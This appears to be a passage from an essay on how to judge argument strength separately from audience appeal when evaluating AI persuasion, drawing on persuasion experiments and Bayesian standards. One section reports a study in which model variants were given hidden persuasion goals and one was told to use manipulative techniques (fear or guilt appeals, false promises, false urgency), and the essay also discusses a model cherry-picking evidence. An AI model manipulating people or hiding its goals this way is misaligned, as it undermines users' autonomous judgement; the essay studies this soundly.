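The data are the evidence the argument offers. The first term covers the case where the evidence is true, and the second covers the case where it is false and the person has to judge the claim on other grounds.

Suppose a student thinks there is a 0.8 chance that the evidence linking a compulsory final exam to higher salaries is true. She gives higher salaries a probability of 0.9 if the evidence is true and 0.4 if it isn't, so her overall estimate is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.8. She already believes the exam would make students anxious, and gives that a probability of 0.8 whether or not the evidence for it is true. If a researcher asks, she will rate the two consequences as equally probable. But only the salary argument had any strength, because its evidence raised her estimate and the evidence about anxiety did not.

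If people didn't notice the flaws, they are poor judges of evidence. But they may be good judges of evidence who were rating how believable they found anxiety, not how well the argument supported it. An evaluator can distinguish these cases by asking people how probable the claim is before the argument as well as after it. An audience that misses the flaws will raise its estimate as much for badly supported claims as for well supported ones.

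### Weak arguments that support the other side

An advocate who cites increased anxiety as a reason for an exam is in effect arguing against it. Hoeken, Hornikx and Linders (2020), in *The Importance and Use of Normative Criteria to Manipulate Argument Quality*, found this problem in the weak arguments of other published studies. Some of these arguments cited a less favourable consequence than the strong arguments did, some cited one that was irrelevant to the participants, and some cited an undesirable one and so were essentially counterarguments.

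If the weak message contains counterarguments, the gap between the two messages doesn't measure how much good arguments persuade, because part of it may come from the weak message moving people away from the position. Petty and colleagues measured the attitudes of 18 other students who had heard no recording, which averaged −0.18. Among students who might face the exam the next year, attitudes averaged about 0.8 above that baseline after the strong arguments and 0.3 below it after the weak ones. So around a quarter of the 1.11 gap apparently came from the weak arguments putting people off.

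That fraction is uncertain because the fall below the baseline was not statistically significant, and the researchers collected the baseline about two years after the main experiment. But without a group that heard no message, they could not have estimated it at all. A study that compares only strong and weak messages could report a large effect of argument quality even if the strong message persuaded nobody.

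Better evidence can also make an argument look weaker in the pretest if the student dislikes the outcome it predicts. The anxiety argument contributed 0.6 × −6 = −3.6 when she gave anxiety a probability of 0.6. If the researcher adds excellent evidence and her estimate rises to 0.9, the contribution falls to 0.9 × −6 = −5.4. The argument's reasons now do more to raise the probability of its claim, so in that sense it is stronger, but it would score lower in the pretest because she likes the exam even less.

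The same thing could happen in a test of an AI model. Suppose a researcher pretests arguments for the city's congestion charge, and the arguments rated strong mention faster buses while those rated weak mention more paperwork for drivers. A model that always picks consequences people like would then seem to produce strong arguments, even without any evidence that the charge would have those consequences.

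### Why rating scales inherit the problem

Listing and coding thoughts is slow, and some of the coding is subjective. Zhao, Strasser and colleagues (2011) therefore developed a nine-question survey in *A Measure of Perceived Argument Strength*. It asks, among other things, whether the arguments are plausible, whether they are important to the respondent, whether they produced positive or negative thoughts, and how good they are overall.

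Scores on the questionnaire correlate highly with the results of thought-listing. This is good evidence that the questionnaire can replace thought-listing, but it also means the questionnaire probably mixes strength with valence in much the same way. A question about importance, in particular, encourages people to rate an argument higher when they care about the consequence it describes.

Hornikx, Weerman and Hoeken (2022), in *An exploratory test of an intuitive evaluation method of perceived argument strength*, varied the two components separately and recorded what happened to the ratings. They wrote four arguments for each of 24 policy proposals and tested them on 121 people in the Netherlands. One proposal was to subsidise eco-friendly washing machines. The benefit was either a significant or a slight fall in water bills, and the source was either a European Parliament committee or Miele,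 which makes washing machines. Average ratings on eight of the nine questions, from 1 to 7, were:

| | Better evidence | Poorer evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Larger benefit | 4.47 | 3.96 |
| Smaller benefit | 4.06 | 3.93 |

When the evidence was good, making the benefit larger raised the rating by 0.41 points. When the benefit was large, improving the evidence raised the rating by 0.51 points. An evaluator who sees one argument score half a point above another therefore can't tell whether it has better evidence or promises a more attractive benefit. When the evidence was poor, the size of the benefit made almost no difference to the rating, so people weren't simply rating how much they liked the outcome.

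The ratings predicted how far people accepted the proposals, with a correlation of 0.77. This doesn't prove that the questionnaire measures argument strength, because neither the evidence nor the size of the benefit had a significant effect on acceptance in this study. The correlation probably comes mostly from differences between the 24 proposals. People may have given higher ratings to arguments for proposals they already liked, in which case the desirability of the conclusion would have raised both the ratings and acceptance.

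Researchers now use similar questionnaires to judge messages written by AI. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* averages nine items into a single score for perceived effectiveness, including "The message is convincing" and "The message said something that is important to me." A smoker with a newborn could agree strongly with the second item whenever a message mentions children, even if its medical claims were wrong. The score is useful for choosing a campaign message, but not for judging whether the model argued well.

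### What the pretest is still good for

The pretest is still a reasonable way to find out which messages an audience will respond to, provided the pilot group resembles that audience. It also helps detect whether people are thinking about a message at all, as Areni acknowledges while noting that it reveals much less about what makes an argument effective. People who aren't paying attention have little reason to react differently to messages about higher salaries and greater anxiety, because they haven't taken in either. A wider gap in reactions to the pretested messages is therefore a sign of closer attention, whatever combination of evidence and desirability produces it.

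The best evidence for this use is Carpenter's 2015 meta-analysis of 134 effects. According to Simply Psychology's *Elaboration Likelihood Model*, it broadly confirmed the model's central prediction, though critics still dispute whether the two routes to persuasion are separate processes. With that many effects, the pattern in the Missouri experiment is unlikely to be a fluke. But averaging can't separate strength from valence if the original experiments varied them together, so the meta-analysis doesn't show that attentive people respond to good evidence.

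In a test of AI persuasion, a pretested pair of messages can help check whether participants are paying attention. Suppose an evaluator changes only the evidence in a model's case for the congestion charge, and both versions move people by 7 points. Participants may be unable to tell good evidence from bad, or they may have barely read the messages. The evaluator could give similar participants a pretested strong message and a pretested weak one about the charge, under the same conditions. If these move people by 12 and 3 points, the participants were probably paying attention, and the result for evidence is worth taking seriously. If the pretested messages also move people by 7 points each, we learn very little about evidence from the experiment, because participants didn't respond to the difference between faster buses and more paperwork either.

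## Choosing a standard of quality that does not depend on the audience

A pilot audience can show which arguments people find convincing, but not which ones they ought to. Hahn (2020), in *Argument Quality in Real World Argumentation*, compares inferring the second from the first to seeing litter on the street and concluding that people ought to drop litter.

The main candidates for a normative standard are critical questions about the reasoning, a measure of how much the evidence supports the claim, fact-checks of individual claims, and rules that separate honest persuasion from manipulation. They test different things, so an argument can do well on one and badly on another.

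### Critical questions

The judges who re-examined the arguments for the senior exam asked critical questions about each type of argument, which argumentation theorists call a scheme. One scheme is "A and B go together, therefore A causes B". Godden and Walton explain in *Advances in the Theory of Argumentation Schemes and Critical Questions* (2007) that the questions test whether the reasons are relevant, acceptable and sufficient.

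*Argument Evaluation and Evidence* discusses whether eating chocolate makes people smarter, as a case of drawing a causal conclusion from a correlation. Suppose a model argues: "People who eat chocolate every week do better on memory tests than people who don't, so chocolate improves your memory." Demollin (2021), in *The argument from correlation to cause in science communication*, lists four things an arguer has to establish before going from a correlation to a cause. Here they are as questions about the chocolate:

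- Do chocolate and good memory really go together? If the researchers tested only twenty people, the difference could easily be chance.
- Is it plausible that chocolate improves memory? The model doesn't suggest how it would.
- Could something else cause both? Richer people may buy more chocolate and also have had more schooling.
- Could memory affect the chocolate? If the researchers asked people how much they had eaten, those with bad memories may have forgotten some of it.

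The model's argument is weak because it answers none of these. Someone who loves chocolate and someone who hates it should both be able to see that.

Similar questions can test arguments that infer an explanation from a sign. *Walton's Argumentation Schemes For Presumptive Reasoning* (1998) gives the example "Bob is biting his nails, therefore Bob is worried about something." A critic should ask how strongly nail-biting is associated with worry and whether something else explains it better. The inference fails if Bob bites his nails constantly.

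Critical questions are better at finding flaws in an argument than at showing that it has none. Godden and Walton say that an argument has to pass every question on its list, but that passing them all doesn't guarantee success, because the list covers only the common ways of failing. Hoffmann and Catrambone (2023) add, in *Bad Arguments and Objectively Bad Arguments*, that the most comprehensive catalogue has roughly a hundred schemes and sub-schemes and is still incomplete, that experts disagree about which questions belong to which scheme, and that it is hard to remember them all. Lumer objects, in *Walton's Argumentation Schemes*, that many of the schemes are fallacious if the aim is to reach true beliefs.

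The questions also don't produce a score, which is a problem for an evaluator comparing two models. If each model's argument leaves one question unanswered, the flaw might be trivial in one argument and fatal in the other.

### How far the evidence should move someone

"No side effects were found, so the drug is safe" has the same structure as "nobody has proved that ghosts don't exist, so they do". Hahn points out that the drug argument keeps this structure whether researchers have run one trial or fifty, and whether the trials were sloppy or thorough. But the number and quality of the trials do affect how well the evidence supports the claim.

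She measures this by asking how much likelier the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. With C for the claim and e for the evidence, the measure is the likelihood ratio:

P(e | C) / P(e | not C)

A ratio of 1 means that the evidence is equally likely either way, so it should change nobody's mind. Bayes' rule then gives the belief that a person should hold after hearing the evidence, starting from the belief she held before:

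P(C | e) = P(e | C) × P(C) / [P(e | C) × P(C) + P(e | not C) × P(not C)]

A reader who thinks the drug is as likely to be safe as not has a P(C) of 0.5. The numbers in this example are invented. Even a safe drug has only a 0.95 chance of a clean result, because patients sometimes fall ill for unrelated reasons. The sloppy trial hardly examined its patients, so it would probably have missed any harm.

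| | Sloppy trial | Thorough trial |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of finding no side effects if the drug is safe | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Chance of finding no side effects if it is unsafe | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Likelihood ratio | 1.19 | 9.5 |
| Justified belief that the drug is safe, starting from 0.5 | 0.54 | 0.90 |

Suppose a model tells some readers about the sloppy trial and others about the thorough one, and both groups move from 0.5 to 0.8. The persuasion effect is 30 points in both groups, but the sloppy trial warrants a move of only about 4 points, while the thorough trial warrants 40.

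Hahn justifies Bayes' rule as the standard on the grounds that people who follow it end up with more accurate beliefs. She measures accuracy by the Brier score, the squared distance between a person's probability and the truth (1 if the claim is true, 0 if it is false). After the sloppy trial, the drug has a 0.54 chance of being safe. A reader who believes it is safe with probability 0.8 gets a penalty of 0.04 if it is and 0.64 if it isn't, which averages about 0.31. If she had ignored the argument and stayed at 0.5, her penalty would have been 0.25 either way, so a true and relevant piece of evidence has made her beliefs less accurate, on average, than if she had never heard it.

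How much a reader's belief should change also depends on their starting belief. The thorough trial should move a reader who starts at 0.2 to 0.70, but it should move a reader who starts at 0.9 only to 0.99. An evaluator comparing arguments should therefore compare likelihood ratios, or compare belief changes among people with the same starting belief.

The main difficulty is estimating the probabilities. For a drug trial, an expert can estimate the chance of missing a harm from the number of patients and how long the researchers followed them. It is much harder to say how likely another city's bus figures would have been if its congestion charge had done nothing. Critical questions help, because most of them are about how the evidence could have come about if the claim were false. If the other city also bought two hundred buses, its buses might well have become faster without the charge,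 so P(e | not C) is high and the ratio is close to 1. Experts will still disagree about the exact figure, so reporting a range is safer than reporting a single number.

### Trust in the source

The calculation so far assumes that the reader knows what the trial found, but usually she has only someone's word for it. Suppose she thinks there is an even chance that her source is honest, and that a dishonest source would report "no side effects" whatever had happened. If the drug is safe, the chance of hearing that report is 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.975. If it is unsafe and the trial was thorough, the chance is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.55. Her belief that the drug is safe should rise from 0.5 to 0.64, instead of 0.90. For the sloppy trial, it should rise to 0.52.

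The quality of the trial makes a difference of 36 points with a trusted source and 12 points with this less trusted one. On the Bayesian account, argument quality and source reliability therefore interact, and a good argument supports its conclusion less when it comes from someone you don't trust.

The Elaboration Likelihood Model, with its two routes to persuasion, gives a different account. Madsen and Wong (2023), in *Comparing predictions from the Elaboration Likelihood Model and a Bayesian model*, tested the two accounts against each other. They gave 260 people short stories in which a woman was choosing between two options, such as two pairs of headphones, and a man recommended one of them. The man was either well-meaning and knowledgeable, or deceptive and quoting someone with little relevant expertise. He supported his recommendation with either data or personal opinion. For half the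 participants, the woman knew a lot about such purchases and had good reason to care, and for the other half, neither was true. Participants then estimated how likely she was to follow the advice.

Relative to an assumed starting point of 0.5, the average estimates changed as follows:

| | Average change |
|---|---|
| Strong argument | +0.11 |
| Weak argument | −0.01 |
| Reliable source | +0.26 |
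| Unreliable source | −0.17 |

Madsen and Wong interpreted the two-route account as predicting that the argument would matter only when the woman thought carefully, and the source only when she didn't. But both mattered in both cases. The Bayesian predictions fitted the participants' answers well (R² = 0.85), and accounting for how carefully the woman thought raised the share of variation explained only from 55% to 56%.

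This is weak evidence against the Elaboration Likelihood Model, though. The theory is about how hard people think about messages they receive themselves, but the experiment varied how hard a fictional character thought. The participants may all have read the stories with equal care. Petty and Cacioppo also allow that careful thinkers may treat the source as relevant information, so finding that the source mattered to a character who thought carefully doesn't contradict them.

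The Bayesian account didn't fit the results perfectly either. When the woman thought carefully, a better argument made a difference of 0.19 with a reliable source and 0.08 with an unreliable one, the same pattern as in the drug calculation. When she didn't, the effect of a better argument no longer depended on the source's reliability.

For someone designing a persuasion test, the most useful result is that the source had more than three times the effect of the argument, although Madsen and Wong note that they used two statements to convey the man's reliability and only one for the quality of his argument. An evaluator who varies the evidence should keep everything about the source the same, including whether people know that it is an AI.

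None of this affects Bayes' rule as a standard, because the rule would still specify how much people should have changed their beliefs even if nobody reasoned that way.

### Checking individual claims

Fact-checking is the easiest standard to apply to thousands of conversations, and the large AI studies used it. But "the trial found no side effects" can be an accurate description of either a sloppy trial or a thorough one, so the statement would score 100% for accuracy in both cases.

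Hoffmann and Catrambone start from an older rule that reasons must be acceptable, relevant and sufficient. Fact-checking bears mainly on whether they are acceptable.

A persuader can exploit this by choosing which facts to mention. Suppose that researchers ran ten independent, thorough trials, and the model mentions one that found no side effects. If the drug is unsafe, each trial has a 0.10 chance of missing the harm, so the chance that at least one of the ten misses it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.65. If the drug is safe, it is almost certain that at least one trial will be clean. A model that would have gone looking for a clean trial has therefore given the reader very little evidence:

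| What the model offers | Accuracy of the claim | Justified belief, starting from 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| The only trial, which was thorough | Accurate | 0.90 |
| The only trial, which was sloppy | Accurate | 0.54 |
| A clean trial picked from ten thorough ones | Accurate | 0.61 |
| A thorough trial that the model made up | Inaccurate | 0.50 |

A reader who didn't know about the other nine trials would reasonably go to 0.90 in the third case. The fault is in how the model selected the evidence, and an evaluator can find it only by looking at what the model left out.

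Sometimes the omission is visible in the argument itself. The economist Nicholas Stern concluded in 2006 that the benefits of strong, early action on climate change far outweigh the costs of not acting. Hoffmann and Catrambone point out that the premises have to cover both what happens if governments act and what happens if they don't. An argument that leaves out either is incomplete, even if all its claims are true. They argue that anyone who understands the conclusion can see this, whatever their politics. Two trained coders who applied the paper's criteria reached "good" to "very good" agreement.

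An average accuracy score also gives every claim equal weight. If a model makes ten claims about the congestion charge and nine are correct, it scores 90%, whether the false claim is the date of a council meeting or the bus figure that the whole argument depends on.

Fact-checking is still necessary for judging soundness because, as Hahn says, neither logic nor probability can tell you whether the premises are true.

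### Rational persuasion and manipulation

The remaining standard concerns how the persuader treats the other person. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut et al., 2024) classifies an AI's output as rational persuasion if it is likely to influence someone by giving them relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Output is manipulation if it works by exploiting cognitive biases or misrepresenting information, in ways likely to damage the person's ability to decide for themselves.

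The definitions separate the process of persuasion from its outcome, so persuasion can cause harm without being manipulative. For example, someone could rationally persuade you to cook a child a nutritious meal when neither of you knows that the child is allergic to an ingredient.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) draws the distinction slightly differently, describing manipulation as influencing someone towards a goal without their full awareness or understanding, and rational persuasion as using honest arguments so that people authentically endorse their new beliefs. Under either definition, an argument can be good while the persuasion is objectionable. Jacobs's *The Pragmatic and Dialectical Dynamics of an Illegitimate Argument* discusses a magazine advertisement in which Shell argued that it shouldn't leave a natural gas project in Nigeria because leaving would hurt the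 Nigerian people and the environment. The argument left out the company's stake, reportedly an investment of $3.6 billion. Shell's motive doesn't make its reasons worse, but readers normally assume that the reasons someone gives are the ones they act on, and they may suspect that Shell would have stayed even if critics had refuted all of them.

El-Sayed and colleagues admit that the distinction is "hard to sustain in practice". Their example is a fitness coach who presents scientific evidence for exercise and also shames a client about their body. Either label would be wrong for the whole conversation, so it makes more sense to label each technique.

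*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine studies of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India. Participants discussed public policy, investments or health supplements with the model, while a control group read information cards that leaned towards one side. Two versions of the model had a hidden goal. One was instructed to use specific manipulative techniques, and the other was instructed not to deceive people or invent misinformation.

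In the public-policy studies, another language model checked the responses for eight techniques, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of responses from the version told to manipulate and in 8.8% of those from the other. On three of four measures of belief and behaviour, both versions influenced people more than the cards did, with no significant difference between the two. In the finance and health studies, the version told to manipulate did better on at least one measure.

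Individual techniques gave mixed results as well. Conversations with appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to change people's beliefs and behaviour, while those in which the model maligned another group were more likely to change beliefs. The model may have appealed to fear when it was already failing to persuade, which is the reverse causation that Demollin tells critics to look for, so the correlation doesn't show that frightening people is ineffective. Akbulut and colleagues also didn't correct these correlations for the number of comparisons, so some of them may be due to chance.

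The main limitation of counting manipulative techniques is that an argument can avoid them all and still be bad. A model could politely and openly present the sloppy trial as proof that a drug is safe, without using any of the eight techniques. A good argument could also be wrongly counted as manipulative, since a warning can be frightening because the danger is real. The count is worth reporting alongside a measure of argument strength, but can't replace one.

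### Is argument quality always relative to an audience?

The argumentation theorist Christopher Tindale holds that evaluating an argument has to take its audience into account, and his critic Jacobs agrees. This is a serious objection to finding an independent standard, and part of it is plainly right. Reasons in a language someone doesn't speak give them no grounds for belief, and El-Sayed and colleagues don't count offering such reasons as rational persuasion. The Bayesian measure depends on the audience too. It starts from a person's existing belief, and someone who knows that a trial lasted only a week should give it a lower likelihood ratio than someone who doesn't.

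The objection is strongest on questions of value. Critics of Stern's report complained that weighing costs against benefits ignores the ethics of harming innocent people and future generations. Hoffmann and Catrambone see no objective way to settle whether climate policy should rest on costs and benefits or on duties. Other critics disputed Stern's discount rate of 1.4% a year, which determines how much future costs count today. At that rate, damage of £1 million in a hundred years counts as about £249,000 now, compared with about £7,600 at 5%. An evaluator who marked an argument down for using the "wrong" rate would be taking sides in the dispute.

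The best reply is that an audience can be wrong. Tindale complained that Shell hadn't shown that the gas project would collapse without it. Jacobs answers that every argument rests at some point on premises that nobody has proved, so a determined sceptic can always make this complaint. What matters is whether there is a positive reason to doubt the premise. An audience might refuse to accept a premise that it ought to accept, and its scepticism can be reasonable or unreasonable, just as the argument can. (He concedes that people will argue about how much scepticism is reasonable.)

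An evaluator can therefore specify what an audience knows and values, and then ask what the argument would justify for that audience. The answer depends on the audience's knowledge and values, but not on whether the argument convinced anyone. Two passengers who value faster buses differently can disagree about the congestion charge without either being wrong, as long as neither overestimates the chance that the charge will speed up the buses.

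This approach works less well when less of the question is factual. If a model's argument is that a city owes more to its residents than to its commuters, there may be no probability to estimate. An evaluator can still look for missing premises and for inconsistency, which Hahn thinks may be the most basic fault an argument can have. For example, an argument is inconsistent if it dismisses commuters because they don't vote in the city, then appeals to the interests of residents' children, who can't vote either. People on both sides can recognize that fault. Even when they agree about such faults, people with different values can reasonably rate the same argument differently, and an evaluator should report that disagreement instead of averaging it into a single quality score.

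## Varying argument strength while holding desirability constant

An experimenter can test whether an audience responds to evidence by changing only the evidence and keeping the proposal and its promised consequence the same. If she instead keeps the evidence the same and changes how attractive the consequence is, she can test whether the audience responds to valence. A factorial design does both in one experiment by giving each combination of evidence and consequence to a different group of people.

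Suppose a model argues that the congestion charge will make either buses or delivery vans a quarter faster. It supports this with either a careful comparison of twenty cities or the example of one city that also widened its main roads that year. Say the comparison justifies a probability of 0.8 and the single city 0.4, and a bus passenger values faster buses at 9 and faster deliveries at 3. The expectancy-value formula, which multiplies probability by value, gives these contributions to her attitude:

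| | Good evidence (0.8) | Poor evidence (0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Faster buses (9) | 7.2 | 3.6 |
| Faster deliveries (3) | 2.4 | 1.2 |

Better evidence adds 3.6 when the argument is about buses but 1.2 when it is about deliveries. An experimenter who tested evidence using a benefit that readers didn't much want would therefore find a small effect, even if every reader followed the formula.

On average, this passenger responds more to the benefit (3.6) than to the evidence (2.4), but this ranking depends on how much the experimenter changed each one. If the single city justified a probability of only 0.2, the evidence would have the larger average effect (3.6, compared with 3.0 for the benefit).

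### The oral exam experiment

The follow-up experiment in *A Normative And Empirical Approach To Petty And Cacioppo's 'Strong' And 'Weak'* varied the evidence while keeping the benefits the same. Sixty students at the University of Nijmegen in the Netherlands read a text in favour of an oral exam for graduating students. Half read that their own university would introduce it the following year, and the other half read that the University of Leiden would introduce it in about ten years.

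Every version promised the same three advantages. The researchers adapted the strong arguments from the American exam materials, removing some of their flaws, then made a weak version by giving each advantage one new flaw:

| Promised advantage | Support in the strong version | Support in the weak version |
|---|---|---|
| Average grades rise by 34% | Figures from a university with the exam | The same figures, plus the information that the university replaced all its lectures with tutorials in the same period |
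| Teachers get better | The Ministry of Education | A teacher at Ghent University |
| Graduates earn higher starting salaries | The universities of Brussels and Leuven | One hotel and catering school in Brussels |

These flaws are easy to see. The researchers also ran several pilots to test whether readers noticed them and judged the strong arguments to be strong, revising the text where necessary.

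Fifteen students read each of the four versions. They listed their thoughts for about three minutes, sorted them into positive, negative and neutral, and rated the exam on four five-point scales, such as from good to bad and from wanted to unwanted. The flaws had no detectable effect on their attitudes or on how many positive or negative thoughts they listed, even among students who might have to take the exam.

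Only 2 of the 302 thoughts mentioned a flaw. About half of the 60 students read a text without the flaws, so if all the students contributed about equally, a fairer figure would be about 2 in 150, which is still very few.

The only difference the researchers found was that students who might face the exam had fewer positive thoughts about it. Some of them rated it sensible and good, but also unwanted and unpleasant. The promised benefits were the same for everyone, so argument valence was probably similar, but the conclusion was less welcome to students who would have to sit the exam.

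The researchers concluded that differences in valence must explain why the original American arguments worked so differently. This experiment didn't test that explanation, because it didn't vary valence.

### When valence varies too

Hustinx, van Enschot and Hoeken, who had also run the oral exam experiment, made the missing comparison in *Argument quality and persuasion in the Elaboration Likelihood Model* (2006). They varied valence, strength and involvement in one experiment with eight combinations. Texts with strong valence persuaded people more than texts with weak valence, but strength didn't affect persuasion. Involvement didn't change either result.

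Hustinx and her colleagues explain this by saying that an argument's strength is harder for readers to see than desirability. This is plausible, because a student knows immediately whether she'd like a higher salary, but to see what is wrong with the salary evidence, she has to notice that a catering school isn't a university and work out why that matters.

The involvement result fits poorly with the Elaboration Likelihood Model, which predicts that people with a personal stake will respond more to argument quality. It also makes indifference a less likely explanation for missing the flaws, since people with a reason to care did no better. But telling people about a future policy may not make them read much more carefully. In the oral exam experiment, the two groups' ratings of how involved they felt differed only modestly (t = 1.82, significant at the 5% level only with a one-sided test).

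These two experiments don't show that valence matters more than strength in general, because the result depends on the size of each change, as with the bus passenger. If an experiment compares a wonderful benefit with a dull one, but decent evidence with slightly worse evidence, valence should have the larger effect. A fairer comparison would use changes that have equal effects under the formula. For example, lowering the probability from 0.8 to 0.5 for a benefit worth 8 reduces the product by 2.4, and so does lowering the benefit from 8 to 5 while keeping the probability at 0.8.

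### Was the experiment too small?

Readers may have missed the flaws, or noticed them and not cared. But the flaws might also have reduced persuasion by an amount the oral exam experiment was too small to detect.

Researchers usually want at least an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. For a two-sided comparison of two equal groups, the number of people needed in each is approximately

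n = 15.7 / d²

where d is the true difference between the groups in standard deviations. Halving the difference therefore quadruples the number of people needed:

| True difference (standard deviations) | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | 32 |
| 0.5 | 63 |
| 0.3 | 174 |
| 0.2 | 392 |

The oral exam experiment compared 30 readers of strong arguments with 30 readers of weak ones, so it could reliably detect only differences of about 0.7 standard deviations or more. An experiment of this size would miss a true difference of 0.3 standard deviations about four times in five.

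The theory's main prediction is about people with a personal stake, and the Nijmegen experiment tested it by comparing two groups of 15 students. That was enough to detect a difference of about one standard deviation. The gap in the 1981 American experiment was 1.11 standard deviations, so one that large would probably have shown up in Nijmegen too. The Nijmegen result is therefore reasonable evidence that flaws like these don't account for the whole American gap, but the experiment could easily have missed a smaller contribution.

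The reported statistics also don't rule out an effect. The difference in attitude between the strong and weak versions was smaller than its standard error, which is about 0.26 standard deviations for groups of 30. Even if the two averages had been identical, the 95% confidence interval would have run from about −0.5 to 0.5 standard deviations.

The thought lists are better evidence that students missed the flaws, because they don't depend on a comparison between small groups. But the researchers asked for thoughts about the subject of the message, not for problems with the reasoning, so a student who felt vaguely unconvinced by the catering school example could have spent her three minutes writing about the stress of oral exams.

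### Readers who did respond to flaws

Sorm (2010) reports a larger and more sensitive experiment in *The good, the bad and the persuasive*. Visitors to a public library in Nijmegen read 34 short texts, each giving one argument and then the claim it was meant to support, and rated their agreement with each claim from 1 to 7. The analysis included answers from about 187 people.

One claim was that playing Mozart in home furnishing shops leads to a higher turnover. In the strong version, the reason was that such shops usually benefit financially from playing classical music. One weak version said the same about popular music, and another said that classical music brought the shops a promotional benefit instead of a financial one. Averaged over different claims, agreement was as follows:

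| Flaw | Agreement without the flaw | Agreement with the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| The evidence was about a different cause | 4.01 | 3.42 |
| The evidence was about a different effect | 4.01 | 3.65 |
| The cause wasn't enough to produce the effect | 4.33 | 3.97 |
| The source had something to gain | 4.43 | 4.17 |

These differences are roughly 0.2 to 0.45 standard deviations. Sorm could detect them because each person judged arguments with every kind of flaw, which controls for how readily each person agrees in general. An experiment comparing two separate groups of 30 people would probably have missed any given difference.

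So the two experiments contradict each other less than they seem to. But the weak oral exam text had three flaws, and if their effects had added up, the total should have been easier to detect than the effect of a single flaw.

The questions used to measure persuasion may explain some of the remaining difference. Sorm asked about the factual claim that the argument supported, whereas the Nijmegen students rated the exam as a whole. Suppose the catering school leads a student to give higher salaries a probability of 0.5 instead of 0.7, and she values them at 8. Her attitude score falls by only 1.6, and that score also includes her worries about revision and nerves. Asking her how likely higher salaries are would give a much better chance of detecting the change.

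Hoeken, Timmers and Schellens (2012), in *Arguing about desirable consequences*, also found that people respond to most, but not all, of the flaws they tested. They asked 235 people with no training in argumentation how far they accepted 30 claims that some consequence was desirable. Each claim came with an argument from analogy, authority or consequences, which the researchers altered to break the rules for that type of argument.

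Schellens, Šorm and colleagues (2017), in *Laypeople's Evaluation of Arguments*, list which flaws mattered in this and related experiments. Acceptance fell when a source was untrustworthy or out of date, when an analogy compared cases that weren't alike, and when a cause wasn't enough to produce its effect. For arguments from consequences, acceptance fell when the consequence was less desirable, but not always when the proposed action was less likely to bring it about. Hustinx and her colleagues found much the same pattern in their experiment. An argument for a congestion charge is an argument from consequences, so evaluators shouldn't assume that people who notice a biased source will also notice that the charge may not work.

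Schellens and colleagues suggest that some of the changes may have been too subtle. Hoeken helped to run most of these studies and supervised Sorm's. A dispute between rival laboratories is therefore unlikely to explain the mixed results, but much of the evidence on both sides comes from the same group of researchers.

### Knowing a flaw when you see one

Interviews by Schellens and colleagues suggest that people can recognize flaws in arguments without formal training in argumentation, so a failure to respond to a flaw may not mean that they don't know it is one. The 108 interviewees, none of whom had such training, imagined applying for a job as a minister's speechwriter. They tried to write a strong and a weak argument for one claim, ranked five to seven arguments for another, and explained their choices.

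For arguments from authority, all 24 people considered the source's expertise and 22 considered its trustworthiness. One woman rejected three footballers' support for nuclear energy because they were known for playing football rather than for knowing about nuclear power. For causal arguments, 19 of 20 people asked whether the cause was enough to produce the effect. For arguments from consequences, 20 of 22 considered whether the proposed action would work, although readers in the experiments didn't always respond to this weakness.

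Only 9 of 20 interviewees commented on how many examples an argument gave, and only 6 of 22 mentioned the costs or disadvantages of a proposal. When asked to write a weak causal argument for a measure, people often wrote an argument against it instead. Researchers made the same mistake in some of their pretested materials.

The interviews show what people can do when asked, and ranking several arguments for the same claim makes the differences much easier to see. Before one of her experiments, Sorm showed 25 people strong and weak versions of arguments for 16 claims side by side. They significantly preferred the strong version for 15 claims, and nobody preferred the weak version for the other one. But someone talking to a chatbot usually sees only one version, and would have to notice that a comparison with similar cities was missing without having seen the version that includes it.

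The interviewers also had to infer the criteria from what people said, for example by counting "he doesn't have a clue" as a comment on expertise. Two raters agreed well on how to sort the comments, but the sorting may still make the interviewees' reasoning look tidier than it was.

Expertise is the clearest case of readers knowing about a flaw without responding to it. In Sorm's main experiment, replacing a relevant expert with someone from the wrong field didn't significantly reduce agreement. But when Sorm asked readers about the sources afterwards, they rated the person from the wrong field as less competent for most of the texts. Readers may have noticed the wrong field during the experiment and decided that the person still knew more than they did. Or, as Sorm acknowledges, they may have noticed it only when she asked.

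Experiments seem to find no effect of argument strength mainly because people often don't look for flaws, and because the experiments are too small to detect the modest effect of the flaws people do find. Inability to recognize flaws explains much less. If two versions of a model's argument persuade people equally, the evaluator shouldn't conclude that her participants can't tell good evidence from bad, because they may not have tried.

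### Does arguing well cost persuasion?

A persuader might worry that stating a case openly will give people more to object to. *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* (2002) examines this using O'Keefe's reviews of experiments that compared more and less open versions of a message. The correlations below come from those reviews, and the last two columns convert them into standard deviations and the number of people an experiment would need in each group to detect them:

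| What the persuader does | Experiments | Correlation with persuasion | Standard deviations | People per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives more complete supporting arguments | 18 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 200 |
| States the overall conclusion | 17 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 390 |
| Makes the conclusion more specific | 18 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 390 |
| Refutes objections instead of ignoring them | 42 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 610 |
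| Names the sources of information | 13 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 800 |
| Mentions objections without refuting them | 65 | −0.05 | −0.10 | 1,570 |

The good practices all help a little. Raising an objection without answering it hurts slightly, which makes sense because it gives people a reason to disagree.

However, a model could do everything in the first five rows and still argue badly. For example, it could state its conclusion, name the city its figures came from, explain its reasoning and rebut two objections, but leave out that the city had widened its roads. Also, the experiments on naming sources mostly used sources that people would probably respect, so we can't assume that naming a poor source would help.

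More complete arguments also usually contain more information, which may persuade people whether or not it is accurate. The reviews are therefore decent evidence that openness does little to reduce persuasiveness, but not that sound reasoning increases it.

The 2002 paper mentions one possible conflict. A persuader with bad arguments would rather people didn't examine them closely. An evaluator could look for this by checking whether a model with a weak case discourages questions.

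### How to build a matched pair

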